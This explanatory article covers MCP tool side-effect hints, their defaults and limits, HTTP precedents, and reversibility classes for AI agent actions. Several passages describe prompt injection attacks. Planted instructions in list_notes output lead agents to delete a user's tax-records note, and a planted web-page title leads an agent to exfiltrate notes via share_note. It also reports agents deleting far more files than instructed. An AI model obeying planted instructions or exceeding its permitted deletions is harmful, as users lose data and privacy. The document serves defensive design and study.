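# Tool-declared side-effect annotations for AI agent actions

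## Why agent tools declare their side effects

An AI agent is a language model running inside a program that lets it act by calling tools. A tool is a function with a name, a plain-language description and a schema of the inputs it accepts. A call to a tool may search a mailbox, overwrite a file or pay an invoice. A side effect is anything the call changes or discloses beyond returning a result to the agent. A side-effect annotation is a label in which the tool's supplier declares these effects before anyone calls the tool, usually as a few true-or-false values, such as whether the tool only reads data or whether it may destroy data. The application running the agent can use the labels to decide when to stop and ask a person, and what to tell that person.

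The most widely used labels are probably those of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that applications use to discover and call tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, after a fourfold rise this year. An MCP tool can carry four optional hints about its behaviour, but the protocol has no mechanism for checking that they match the tool's code.

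### The path of a tool call

MCP splits the work between a server and a host. The server is the program that supplies the tools and runs them. The host is the application the user works in, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It runs the model, forwards the model's calls and can ask the user first. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) gives the host responsibility for consent and authorisation. (Inside the host, one "client" component per server handles the connection, and MCP documents often write "client" where the host's behaviour is at issue.)

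Take a server that keeps a user's notes and offers four tools:

| Tool | Arguments | What running it does |
|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | none | returns the identifier and title of every note |
| `add_note` | title, text | creates a note |
| `delete_note` | note_id | removes a note for good |
| `share_note` | note_id, email | sends a copy of a note to an address |

Suppose the user types "clear out my old drafts". The host has already fetched the four tool definitions from the server with a `tools/list` request, and it now gives them to the model along with the user's message. The model calls `list_notes` to see what exists, then proposes a call to `delete_note` with an identifier filled in. No note has changed yet. The host can show the proposal to the user, refuse it, or send it to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs its code only when that request arrives. The host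 then passes the result back to the model, which chooses its next step. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a session can repeat this loop hundreds of times.

The user can be consulted about a tool call at two points. The host can prompt the user before it forwards the call, and the server can ask the user a question after the call arrives, through a mechanism called elicitation, if the host relays the question. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Neither Side Confirms*, observe that the server cannot see whether the host has already prompted. Under the working draft of the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD always be a human in the loop" who can deny a call, but the application determines the form of the interaction.

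### Who can see what

The model chooses a tool from its name, schema and description, without reading its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this the visibility gap. In their example, a tool's description mentions only a weather query, but its code also stores the city in a usage history, updates a user profile and reports the query to an analytics service. The developer may have had good reasons for this, but a model or user couldn't tell from the description that asking about the weather leaves a record.

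The host has more information than the model because it also receives the annotations and can hold a call while it inspects the exact arguments. Like the model, though, it normally doesn't have access to the implementation. Someone could at least read the source of an MCP server that runs on the user's machine, but if the server is a remote service, only the supplier knows what code is currently running.

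The server receives little information about the user. By design, it does not receive the whole conversation and cannot see into other servers. In an example from the Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement, a call names a tool, `search`, and includes one argument, "otters", and some details about the calling application, but gives no reason for the search. Similarly, when a notes server receives `delete_note`, its code determines whether the deletion is permanent, but it cannot tell whether the user asked for it. The host has the user's request but not the server's code, so a declaration of side effects gives it some information about what the tool does, which it can use when deciding whether to ask the user first.

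### Asking about everything or about nothing

Side-effect declarations matter mainly because models sometimes make calls their users didn't want. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files, and in 130 of them the model had taken a wrong action. One agent, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all the project's code. The reports show how agents fail but can't be used to estimate how often, because they include only the cases people wrote up.

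Another 21 of those reports involved prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in content that the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if the user had written them. Yao and colleagues tested this on a small notes server by asking an agent to look through the notes and delete one, "old draft". The output of the harmless `list_notes` tool ended with a planted instruction to delete "tax records 2025" as well. Four of five low-cost models carried out the extra deletion in 479 of their 960 runs, and the fifth never did. Susceptibility varies widely between models. In tests that Anthropic commissioned and reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average against its own latest models running without added safeguards, and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with full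 access.

A host that knows nothing about effects has two simple policies open to it. It can ask before every call, which is what the 2025 principles of the Model Context Protocol (2025) demand, on the ground that tools amount to arbitrary code execution. Or it can let everything through. Asking every time wears people down: when Anthropic had a clearly dangerous command slipped into the prompts of 1,053 paid testers, they caught it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% of the time after fifty or more earlier prompts. (Anthropic published the figures to promote an automated alternative to prompting, though the decline over a session is hard to explain away.)

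When tools declare their side effects, the host can prompt the user for some calls instead of all or none. It can run `list_notes` without asking and request approval before running `delete_note` or `share_note`. If an agent lists the notes ten times for every deletion, the user sees one prompt instead of eleven and has some reason to read it.

The host needs to know about a side effect before the call unless the user can review the effect afterward and discard it. Zhong and colleagues built a filesystem, YoloFS, that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so the user reviews what actually happened and nobody has to predict it. This works for overwritten and deleted files on the user's machine. It doesn't help with `share_note`, because a sent email can't be taken back, or with notes stored on someone else's server. Even YoloFS has to ask before an agent reads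 a sensitive file, because a read can't be undone.

### Mechanics and consequences

Once the host decides to ask, it has to put something on the screen. The cheapest option is the call as the model wrote it:

`delete_note {"note_id": "n-4471"}`

That describes the mechanics with a function name and its raw arguments. A description of the consequence would read *Permanently deletes the note "tax records 2025"*. Both are accurate, but a user who wanted to clear out old drafts will spot the problem in the sentence and probably miss it in the call.

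The sentence contains facts that the raw call lacks, including the title of note n-4471 and the fact that the function deletes notes outright instead of moving them to a trash folder. An annotation can indicate that the tool deletes, and perhaps that the deletion is permanent. The title has to come from the server's data, because the supplier wrote the annotation once for the whole tool, before this call existed.

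*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that most approval prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user the least information of any kind of prompt. Zhong and colleagues found uninformative prompts among the causes in 31 of their 290 reports. Approving `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it authorises whatever the script contains.

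There is some evidence that better text in approval prompts changes decisions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 80 volunteers approved or denied an agent's proposed actions under four prompt designs. People approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when they saw a short conventional description, and 43.3% when they saw the exact arguments. Adding the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps reduced approvals to 32.5%, and summarizing the same facts as a statement of the consequence reduced them to 24.2%. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the true gain from adding the consequence statement could be zero. Much of the added information concerned the history of the task, which a label on a single tool could not have supplied.

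Other researchers have studied which consequences to show people. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) organises permissions around spending, sending, deleting and access to private information. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, recommends showing whether the user could recover from the action. For `delete_note`, the word "permanently" provides this information, which users could not get from a function name and an identifier alone.

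### Where effect information comes from

A host can learn what `delete_note` does from the supplier's claims, a check of the code, or an enforced limit on what the code can do.

Suppliers can declare a tool's side effects through annotations, descriptions and any other information the server provides about itself. This takes almost no effort, works for remote services, and lets suppliers explain what an action does, such as that a deletion is permanent or that sharing a note sends its full text. These declarations are only as reliable as the supplier. *Class ToolAnnotations*, part of the documentation for the Model Context Protocol's C# development kit, warns that clients should never base decisions about tool use on annotations from untrusted servers.

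A check compares the declaration with the implementation, and its value depends on the checker. Shi and colleagues use a language model to compare descriptions with code, which finds many mismatches but makes some errors. A compiler for a language with an effect system can do better by rejecting any code whose tracked effects go beyond its declared type. Both methods require access to the code, and the host also needs some assurance that the server runs the code that passed. A host connecting to a remote notes service may have neither the code nor that assurance.

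An enforced limit, by contrast, does not require anyone to understand the code. If a sandbox denies the notes server all network access, `share_note` cannot send an email, whatever its author wrote or intended. The weakness is that a limit only rules things out. According to Visual Studio Code's *MCP configuration reference*, the editor automatically approves tool confirmations for a server running in its sandbox, because the environment is controlled. But a notes server needs write access to the notes. If the sandbox grants it, `delete_note` can remove the tax records without a prompt, even though the sandbox is working as designed. Zhong and colleagues note more generally that a sandbox cannot prevent misuse of the files it leaves accessible.

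A post on the Model Context Protocol blog about the future of annotations makes a related distinction between hints, which inform decisions, and contracts, which enforce them. Anyone proposing a label that is valuable only when it is true is asking for a contract, which, according to the post, belongs in the authorisation layer, the transport or the runtime.

### How a declaration fails

A declaration can be missing, wrong by mistake, or a lie.

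Missing declarations are common. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found annotations on 325 of 1,856 tools. The host can at least detect a missing annotation, assume the tool could do harm, and ask the user before running it, though some of these prompts will be for harmless tools.

Mistakes are harder to notice. Suppose an early version of `delete_note` moved notes to a trash folder, so its author declared it non-destructive. A later version removed the folder, but the label stayed. The declaration is now understated, meaning that it omits an effect the code has. Shi and colleagues attribute many mismatches to ordinary causes such as stale documentation and features that change over time. Their detector compared tools' names, schemas and descriptions with their code, and flagged 9.93% of 19,200 tools from Python servers as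 inconsistent. This figure does not measure the error rate of the four hints.

A supplier can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only, either by mistake or on purpose. The host receives the same value in both cases and can't tell malice from neglect, although the remedies differ. The draft specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. This is a sensible defence against dishonest suppliers, but it does much less about mistakes. A user may have every reason to trust the notes server's developer and still lose the trash folder because a tool was mislabelled.

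When the protocol's developers first reviewed the proposal for annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, wondered how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The answer depends on whether the host is skipping a prompt or writing one. To skip the prompt for `list_notes`, the host relies on a claim that the code changes nothing and discloses nothing. If that claim is false, the call runs without anyone looking at it. To write the prompt for `delete_note`, the host needs a description of the effect that is specific enough for a person to read. If that description is false, the person looks at the call but is misled. A sandbox can establish that an effect is impossible but can't supply the prompt's wording, while a supplier's description can supply the wording but can't establish that it is true. Whether a source is good enough to skip a prompt is therefore a separate question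 from whether it is good enough to write one.

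## The four hints in the Model Context Protocol

A server sends a tool's hints in the same message as the tool's name and description. For `delete_note`, part of the server's reply to a `tools/list` request could look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "delete_note",
  "annotations": {
    "readOnlyHint": false,
    "destructiveHint": true,
    "idempotentHint": true,
    "openWorldHint": false
  }
}
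```

Besides the four hints, the annotations can include a `title`, which is a display name for people to read.

### What each hint claims

The Python development kit's copy of the schema for the revision of 28 July 2026, Model Context Protocol's *v2026_07_28*, gives the hints these meanings:

| Hint | If true | If false | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | the tool does not modify its environment | it may modify its environment | false |
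| `destructiveHint` | the tool may make destructive updates | it makes only additive updates | true |
| `idempotentHint` | repeating a call with the same arguments has no additional effect on the environment | repeating a call may have a further effect | false |
| `openWorldHint` | the tool may interact with an open world of external entities, as a web search does | its domain is closed, like that of a memory tool | true |

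The schema explains what both true and false mean only for `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint`. For `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`, false most naturally means that the supplier promises nothing. A tool with `readOnlyHint: false` might change something on every call or on one call in a thousand.

Each hint has one value that commits the supplier to a limit on what the tool does, and the default is always the other value. A supplier who sets `readOnlyHint` to true rules out any modification, and one who sets `destructiveHint` to false rules out deleting and overwriting. A host that follows the defaults therefore assumes that an unlabelled tool may change things, destroy data, do more damage if repeated and reach outside systems.

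The defaults treat unlabelled tools as unsafe because wrongly treating a tool as safe can do much more harm than wrongly treating it as unsafe. If a developer forgets to label `list_notes`, the user sees an unnecessary prompt. If a missing label meant "read-only", the host could run an unlabelled `delete_note` without asking anyone. Typing mistakes also lead to an extra prompt. *MCP Tool Annotations* (Nuri, 2025) describes how version 1 of the Python kit accepts the misspelt field `read_only_hint` without an error and sends it under a name that hosts don't recognise, so the host applies the default.

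For the defaults to work, software has to distinguish a missing value from false. In many programming languages, an unset true-or-false field reads as false, so software would take an unset `destructiveHint` as the author's claim that the tool never deletes anything. Nuri notes that the Go development kit avoids this by storing `destructiveHint` and `openWorldHint` as pointers, which can be empty. Hosts also have to apply the defaults, and some do so only in part.

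### Which combinations carry meaning

Under the schema, `destructiveHint` and `idempotentHint` are meaningful only when `readOnlyHint` is false, because a read-only tool changes nothing, however many times it is called. `openWorldHint` applies whether or not the tool is read-only, because a tool can read from the web as well as write to it.

Four true-or-false values allow sixteen settings, but this rule reduces them to ten meanings. Two apply to read-only tools (open or closed), and the other eight apply to tools that can make changes.

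A host has to check `readOnlyHint` first. The protocol's early documentation, in the commit *Add documentation for tool annotations*, gives the example of a `web_search` tool that sets `readOnlyHint` and `openWorldHint` to true and omits the other hints. A host that filled in the defaults without this check would record the web search as both read-only and destructive. Some tool authors set `destructiveHint: false` on their read-only tools anyway, to make the intent clear.

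Among tools that make changes, the destructive and idempotent hints vary independently:

- Adding a note is additive, and repeating the call creates a second note.
- Adding the tag "work" to a note is additive, but repeating the call does nothing more.
- Deleting note n-4471 is destructive, and repeating the call does nothing more.
- Deleting the oldest note is destructive, and repeating the call deletes another one.

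Nuri's own server manages applications on Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that run software together). With three groups of tools switched on, it offers 23 tools, of which 15 are labeled read-only, six destructive and two additive. The two additive tools start or install something.

### Labels for the notes server

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `destructiveHint` | `idempotentHint` | `openWorldHint` |
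|---|---|---|---|---|
| `list_notes` | true | no meaning | no meaning | false |
| `add_note` | false | false | false | false |
| `delete_note` | false | true | true | false |
| `share_note` | false | false | false | true |

`list_notes` returns identifiers and titles from the user's own collection and changes nothing, so it is read-only and closed. The closed label doesn't guarantee that the returned text is trustworthy. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues, the planted instruction was in the output of a tool also named `list_notes`.

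`add_note` is additive because it creates a note without changing existing ones. It isn't idempotent, because a host that repeats the call after a dropped connection may leave the user with two copies. The early documentation gives the same four values to a tool that creates a database record. If `add_note` instead replaced any existing note with the same title, it would be destructive, because it would overwrite data, and idempotent, because a second identical call would change nothing.

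`delete_note` permanently deletes a note, so it is destructive. It is idempotent as long as the server never reuses an identifier, since a second call finds nothing to delete.

`share_note` is the hardest to label. The only sensible value for `readOnlyHint` is false, because the call sends an email, and a read-only label could let the host send it without asking. An author thinking only of the notes database could still call the tool read-only, since the note doesn't change, and the schema doesn't clearly forbid this because it doesn't define "environment". The tool is not idempotent, because two calls send two emails, and it is open-world because the address can belong to anyone.

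`destructiveHint: false` is correct for a tool that sends email. Sending an email adds a message and deletes nothing, so the schema counts it as an additive update, even though nobody can take the message back. None of the four hints can mark an action as irreversible. The tool's author could leave `destructiveHint` at true to make a prompt more likely, but if the host then warned the user about deleted data, the warning would be false.

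### Where the hints came from

The hints entered the protocol in the 26 March 2025 revision. Dumbris (2026) attributes the proposal to Basil Hosmer at Anthropic in *MCP Tool Annotations*, a post on an MCP proxy's blog. Justin Spahr-Summers questioned the use of an untrusted flag but granted that the information would be very useful if it were reliable. The Model Context Protocol blog quotes Hosmer's stricter view that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the title.

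As a compromise, the developers called every annotation a hint and required clients to distrust hints by default, but a client with good reason to trust a particular server may rely on its hints more heavily. The current revision, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), keeps the requirement: "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers." The page for the preceding revision has the same sentence. Nuri, who has followed the hints since May 2025, reports that three later revisions did not change the number of hints or their defaults.

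Hosmer's rule works well with the defaults. A host that ignores an untrusted server's hints falls back on the defaults, which assume the worst case, so it asks about every call. Ignoring an untrusted `destructiveHint: true` changes nothing, since the default is also true. The host loses only the hints that would have let it ask less often, which are the ones a dishonest supplier has a reason to fake. So one answer to Spahr-Summers is that a client can ignore the flag until it trusts the server, and be no worse off than if the server had never sent it.

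The title fits this scheme less well. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, the title is useful even from an untrusted server because the worst outcome is a bad display name. This seems to understate the risk if the name appears in an approval prompt. A deletion tool titled "Tidy up notes" can mislead the person reading the prompt, so Hosmer had reason to include titles in his rule.

The official texts also differ on how far a client may rely on hints. The specification restricts the use of hints only when they come from untrusted servers. The early documentation advised clients never to base security-critical decisions solely on annotations, and made no exception for trusted servers. The specification's page on tools does not define a trusted server, and Nuri observes that in practice users decide whether to trust a server when they install or enable it.

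### Safe and idempotent requests on the web

Programmers tried labels of this kind long before agents existed. Every request a browser sends over HTTP, the protocol of the web, begins with a method such as GET, which fetches a page, or DELETE, which removes something. Section 9.2 of the current HTTP standard, *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), covers two properties of methods that closely match `readOnlyHint` and `idempotentHint`.

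An HTTP method is safe if it is effectively read-only. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, from a widely used web developer reference, gives GET, HEAD and OPTIONS as common examples and explains that browsers can fetch pages in advance because such requests should do no harm. A method is idempotent if several identical requests are meant to have the same effect on the server as one. MDN's *Idempotent* explains that a client can therefore safely resend a request when it doesn't know whether the first one arrived. All safe methods are idempotent, while PUT and DELETE are idempotent but not safe. POST, which submits forms, has neither guarantee. These two properties don't distinguish additive changes from destructive ones, or closed systems from open ones.

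In May 2005, software that relied on these rules caused people to lose data. Google had released Web Accelerator, which made browsing feel faster by fetching linked pages before the user clicked on them. Signal v. Noise's *Google Web Accelerator* (2005), on the blog of the software company 37signals, gives a first-hand account. Users of the company's organiser, Backpack, reported that their pages were disappearing. The company traced the losses to the accelerator, which was following every link on a page, including links that said "delete this". The company warned other developers that a scripted "are you sure?" prompt on a delete link gave no protection, because the accelerator ignored the script and followed the link.

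Other commenters on the post reported similar trouble. One had lost sales leads from a company database, and another could not stay logged in to webmail because the accelerator kept following the sign-out link. But the accounts conflict on the mechanism. Some commenters could not get the program to fetch ordinary links at all, and one saw it fetch a link only after the pointer had rested on it. By October, Google's position was that the program fetched only links that should have no side effects, according to a statement Deaton (2005) quoted in *Google Web Accelerator* on a WordPress developers' mailing list. The program relied on the HTTP standard's definition of GET as safe, and in practice skipped encrypted pages and addresses containing a question mark.

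Web developers argued about who was at fault. Under the standard of the time, GET requests "SHOULD NOT" do anything except retrieve data. Willison (2005) pointed out in *Fighting RFCs with RFCs* that this phrase is formally defined as weaker than a prohibition. David Heinemeier Hansson of 37signals argued that many developers had thought a login page justified departing from the rule, since it kept out automated visitors. The programmer Ian Bicking accused Google of ignoring the web as it actually was. Several commenters countered that anyone who deletes data through GET has broken the convention that lets other software work with the site.

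Both sides were partly right, but for agent tools the most important point is when the mislabelling became dangerous. A delete link that used GET was mislabelled from the start, but it did little harm while only people clicked on it. It became dangerous when a program began to act on the label. Similarly, a host that starts skipping prompts for tools labelled read-only suddenly depends on labels whose accuracy may never have mattered before.

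MCP improves on the web in one respect, because a tool's author has to write `readOnlyHint: true` to declare the tool read-only. An ordinary web link sends a GET request automatically, so a developer who used one for a deletion declared the deletion safe without meaning to. Automation can bring this problem back. A code change by the developer mattt (2025) lets a program that turns web interfaces into MCP tools set the hints from each request's HTTP method. If the original interface deletes through GET, the new tool may be labeled read-only even though no person chose that label.

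HTTP has the advantage that the client picks the method for each request, so a browser can send GET to request only a read. Every MCP tool call uses the same `tools/call` request, so the host has no standard way to request only a read.

### When the effect depends on the arguments

Suppose the notes server gains a fifth tool, `run_query`, which accepts any SQL statement. `SELECT title FROM notes` lists the titles, and `DELETE FROM notes` deletes every note. The tool's author has to choose one set of labels for both.

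A truthful declaration has to cover every call the tool accepts. If E(a) is the set of effects that a call with arguments a can have, the declared effects D must satisfy

E(a) ⊆ D for every a that the input schema allows.

A tool that runs one destructive statement among millions of harmless ones still requires `destructiveHint: true`. The accurate labels for `run_query` are destructive, not read-only and not idempotent, with `openWorldHint` depending on whether the database can reach other systems. These labels nearly match the defaults, so adding them gives the host almost no information. The specification's page on tools includes a similar tool, `execute_sql`, without annotations.

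Nuri advises splitting such a tool in two. The notes server could offer `search_notes` for reading and `run_statement` for everything else, and the host would need to prompt only for the second. The server must then refuse writes through `search_notes`, for example by connecting to the database with an account that cannot write. Otherwise `search_notes` would have the same false label as the original tool.

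HTTP's designers did something similar. Developers had often used POST for long queries because GET has no defined place for them, but POST doesn't indicate that a request only reads data. *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft from the internet standards organization IETF, proposed a method that carries the query in the request body and is explicitly safe and idempotent. http.dev's *HTTP Methods* now lists it as RFC 10008.

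A host could instead read the SQL, since it has the exact arguments before it forwards the call. This works for plain statements, but in some databases a `SELECT` can call a stored function that writes. The host would need to know about that function, so the server is better placed to judge. The charter of the Model Context Protocol group on tool annotations lists hints that change between calls as an open question, and a related proposal for checking a call before it runs is still a draft.

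### Borderline labels

The remaining hard cases concern tools that behave the same way on every call but fit the definitions badly.

Most servers record the requests they receive. Under a strict reading of "does not modify its environment", that record is a modification, and hardly any tool could count as read-only. HTTP allows a server to log a safe request or keep statistics because, as MDN explains, the client did not ask for that change. The older HTTP standard, which a commenter quoted during the Web Accelerator dispute, added that users cannot be held accountable for side effects they did not request. This rule settles who is responsible for side effects, but it doesn't tell a person approving a call what will happen.

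A more useful test for read-only agent tools is whether the user could later notice a change or object to it. A tool still counts as read-only if its only change is an entry in an access log that the operator keeps for maintenance. A mail tool that marks each message as read does not, because the user may then overlook a message. The weather tool described by Shi and colleagues isn't read-only either, because it updates a user profile. A tool whose purpose is to write to a log is also not read-only. Quarkiverse's *MCP Annotations*, the documentation for a Java extension, classes appending to logs as an additive update.

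Quarkiverse counts overwriting as destructive, but an `edit_note` tool might store the previous text each time it saves a new one. Every edit then adds a row to the database and removes nothing, so the tool's author could defend `destructiveHint: false`, even though the user's earlier text is no longer in the note. The label seems fair if the server keeps the old version and the user can find and restore it without special help. If the server discards old versions after thirty days, the tool still destroys data, only later. An author in doubt can leave the hint at true, which will cause some extra prompts.

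The early MCP documentation marks its `delete_file` example as idempotent, but IBM's *Tool annotations* marks a `delete-file` tool as not idempotent. The difference may arise because a second call often returns an error, since the file is already gone. But the hint concerns the tool's effect on its environment, which an error message doesn't change. HTTP treats DELETE as idempotent by the same standard, so the MCP example is the better model.

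Repeating a call marked as idempotent can still do damage if a file path comes back into use. If the agent deletes `report.txt`, the user creates a new file with that name, and the host then repeats the call, it deletes the new file. An identifier that the server never reuses avoids this. The hint also doesn't mean the first call is safe, since that call can do all the damage by itself.

The early documentation for the open-world hint contrasts a closed system, such as a database, with an open one, such as the web, but many business tools lie somewhere between. *Tool annotations*, by the sales software vendor Outreach, marks every tool as open-world because each one contacts the company's own backend. Nuri also marks tools for a Kubernetes cluster as open-world, but calls this a judgement call. Nuri reports that OpenAI's reference for plugin developers does not count a private workspace as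 open merely because someone else hosts it.

Outreach's reading would make `list_notes` open-world whenever the notes service is remote. This is cautious, but it marks nearly every online tool as open-world, so the hint gives the host little information. The narrower reading, which the table above follows, can miss real exposure. For example, a company's support system may sit entirely inside its network, but customers write the tickets, and any of them could plant an instruction for an agent. The Model Context Protocol blog acknowledges that "external" may mean beyond the local machine or beyond the corporate network, depending on where the server runs. It recommends treating whatever counts as external for a tool as a possible source of untrusted content. But the server's developer usually sets the hint before anyone deploys the server, and only the people who run it know who can write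 to the systems behind it.

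## What the four hints leave out

Even if every supplier set all four hints correctly and every host relied on them, a host could still pay an invoice twice or let an agent email a private note to a stranger. The hints describe a tool in general, while these failures depend on what happens after a particular call or on which other tools the agent has.

### What happened and what the host observed

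*When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) studies tasks in which every call works but the outcome is still wrong. In the paper's example, an agent has 1,500 euros for a trip. To save time, it books a 900-euro flight and a 700-euro hotel in parallel. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget, so the agent abandons the trip and cancels the hotel. The flight is non-refundable, so the user loses 900 euros.

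Their model separates events from observations. An event is something that happened in the world, such as a payment or a cancellation. An observation is what the calling program learned about a call's outcome, and it can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown". A payment either went through or didn't, so "unknown" describes only the caller's knowledge.

This model yields eight anomalies in three families. The uncertainty family arises when it is unclear whether a call took effect and the host repeats it, reverses it or carries on anyway. The workflow family covers effects that outlast an abandoned task, come too early or depend on something the agent later withdraws. The interaction family involves another agent's work or an outsider's reaction.

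| Family | Example | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | a host pays an invoice twice | a way for the server to recognise a repeated request |
| Uncertainty | a host completes an order although the payment failed | a reliable report of the outcome |
| Uncertainty | a host refunds a payment that never went through | checking the outcome before refunding |
| Workflow | a flight booking survives a cancelled trip | a provisional booking, or a cancellation that fully works |
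| Workflow | a job offer goes out before approval, which is then denied | a dry run, or a hold that expires |
| Workflow | invitations name a room that the agent later releases | tracking which effects depend on which |
| Interaction | two agents publish incompatible versions of a file | a mediator that puts the updates in order |
| Interaction | a supplier acts on an offer that the agent then withdraws | control over who sees the offer, and when |

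The double payment shows why the model keeps events and observations apart:

| Step | In the world | What the host has observed |
|---|---|---|
| The host calls `pay_invoice` | one payment | nothing yet |
| The confirmation gets lost | one payment | outcome unknown |
| The host repeats the call | two payments | one successful payment |

The host's record looks correct, so it has no reason to look for a mistake. Its other options after the lost confirmation were also risky. If it had assumed success, it might have completed an unpaid order. If it had issued a refund, it might have refunded money that never left the account. If it had waited, the task might never have finished. In a conventional distributed database, this uncertainty is temporary because the participants run a recovery protocol. A third-party tool usually runs no such protocol, so the uncertainty lasts until the tool offers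 a way to resolve it.

`idempotentHint` helps with only one of these options, repeating the call. If the hint is false, a careful host won't repeat the payment, but the hint doesn't show whether the first one worked. If the hint is true, repeating the call is safe, but the hint doesn't distinguish a retry from a second payment that the user wants. For example, a user may owe the same supplier 50 euros twice, and a server that ignores every repeat of "50 euros to this supplier" will drop the second payment.

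The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the caller attaches to one intended payment and reuses on every retry. The server makes the payment the first time it receives the key and treats later requests with that key as repeats. The hint has no field for a key. A supplier can add one to the tool's input schema, but then the host has to know which argument is the key and keep its value unchanged across retries. If the model generates a new key for a retry, the server will pay again. A correct key prevents the duplicate payment, but the host learns what happened the first time only if the server also returns the original result.

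A newer MCP feature called tasks fills part of this gap. The server returns a handle that the host can use later to check the call's status. But the handle can get lost in transit, just as the confirmation did, and cancelling a task doesn't undo what it has already done.

A withdrawn offer can cause problems even when the host has perfect information. A supplier might order materials after receiving an agent's offer, and successfully withdrawing the offer would not undo that purchase. The only general protection is to delay the offer until the decision is final. That isn't always possible, because an agent negotiating a price has to make an offer to learn the other side's answer. An accurate `openWorldHint: true` would show that the tool reaches outsiders, but not who will see the offer or how soon they could act on it.

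Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints cannot fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight anomalies. This is a limit of the vocabulary, so it would remain even if all 98,291 tools in their survey carried every hint. They leave formal proofs for later work. Their standard comes from database transactions and is stricter than a host needs to decide whether to show a prompt. But a person approving a payment could use some of the missing information, especially whether the payment is reversible.

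### Destructive is not the same as irreversible

`destructiveHint` is a poor guide to whether someone can undo an action. The `share_note` call in the earlier example destroys nothing, but it can't be taken back. Overwriting a file is destructive, yet a host can restore the file if it saved a copy first.

In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) explains, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration:

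- A complete record of the earlier state exists.
- The agent's account already has the authority to write that state back without anyone else's help.
- No outsider has seen the change or acted on it.

A server log containing the text of a deleted note might meet the first condition but fail the second if only an administrator can restore the note. The withdrawn offer fails the third condition.

They sort tool calls into five classes:

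| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | no effect | act without asking |
| R1 | the agent can restore the earlier state exactly | act, then notify the user |
| R2 | a further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | ask, or use a budget approved in advance |
| R3 | recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | ask every time |
| R4 | irreversible | never act without explicit authorisation |

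Their software can also estimate a class from a trusted tool's hints. It puts read-only tools in R0 and all other open-world tools in R4. Of the rest, additive tools go in R1 and destructive ones in R3. On the notes server, this gives the right class for `list_notes`, `add_note` and `share_note`, but it puts `delete_note` in R3, although a permanent deletion with no backup belongs in R4. No combination of hints leads to R2, so a hotel booking that the user can cancel for a small fee ends up in the same class as an email.

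Waghmare and Sufi compared these estimates with the labels in their own registry for 481 tools. The two differed for 118 tools, and the estimates from the hints were more cautious for 85 of them and less cautious for 33. For 20 tools, a host relying on the hints would have skipped an approval that the registry label required. A difference doesn't necessarily mean the hints were wrong, because the registry labels are drafts written with AI assistance. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions, the resulting ratings matched the registry for only 75.

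Some of this disagreement is unavoidable because reversibility depends on circumstances outside the tool. In their tests, reopening a closed browser tab brought back unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari. All three lost unsaved text from a rich-text editor. Restoring the saved copy of a file erased any edits someone else had made after the agent's. A supplier who labels a tool "reversible" can't know whether the user's browser keeps drafts or whether a colleague will edit the file.

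Researchers also disagree about what counts as compensating for an action. *Task-State Governance* (2026) counts a cancellation message as compensation for a mistaken notification. Waghmare and Sufi put any intended delivery of content to outsiders in R4, even if the agent can delete the message afterwards. Their stricter rule seems better for approval prompts, since a recipient may act before the correction arrives.

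The hints also leave out the size of an effect. `delete_note` removes one note, but a tool that empties the whole collection would have the same four values. The host can sometimes get the missing details from the arguments, such as the recipient's address in `share_note` or the amount in a payment, if it knows which argument to read. In other cases only the server has the information. For example, a call to delete folder 12 doesn't show how many notes the folder contains.

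### Tools that are dangerous together

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker who controls some of the untrusted content can plant an instruction in it that tells the agent to read the private data and send it out.

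The notes server can supply all three. Suppose the user saves a web page as a note, and the page's title contains a planted instruction. The agent calls `list_notes`, which returns this title along with the titles and identifiers of the user's private notes. If the model follows the instruction, it calls `share_note` with the identifier of "tax records 2025" and the attacker's address.

The hints on both tools are accurate, but the theft depends on having both tools in one session. `list_notes` would be much less dangerous if the agent had no way to send anything. Its developer can't describe this risk in a label, because users add other suppliers' tools later. The Model Context Protocol blog describes an attack that combined a malicious calendar entry, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. It concludes that the risk belongs to the session and not to any single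 server.

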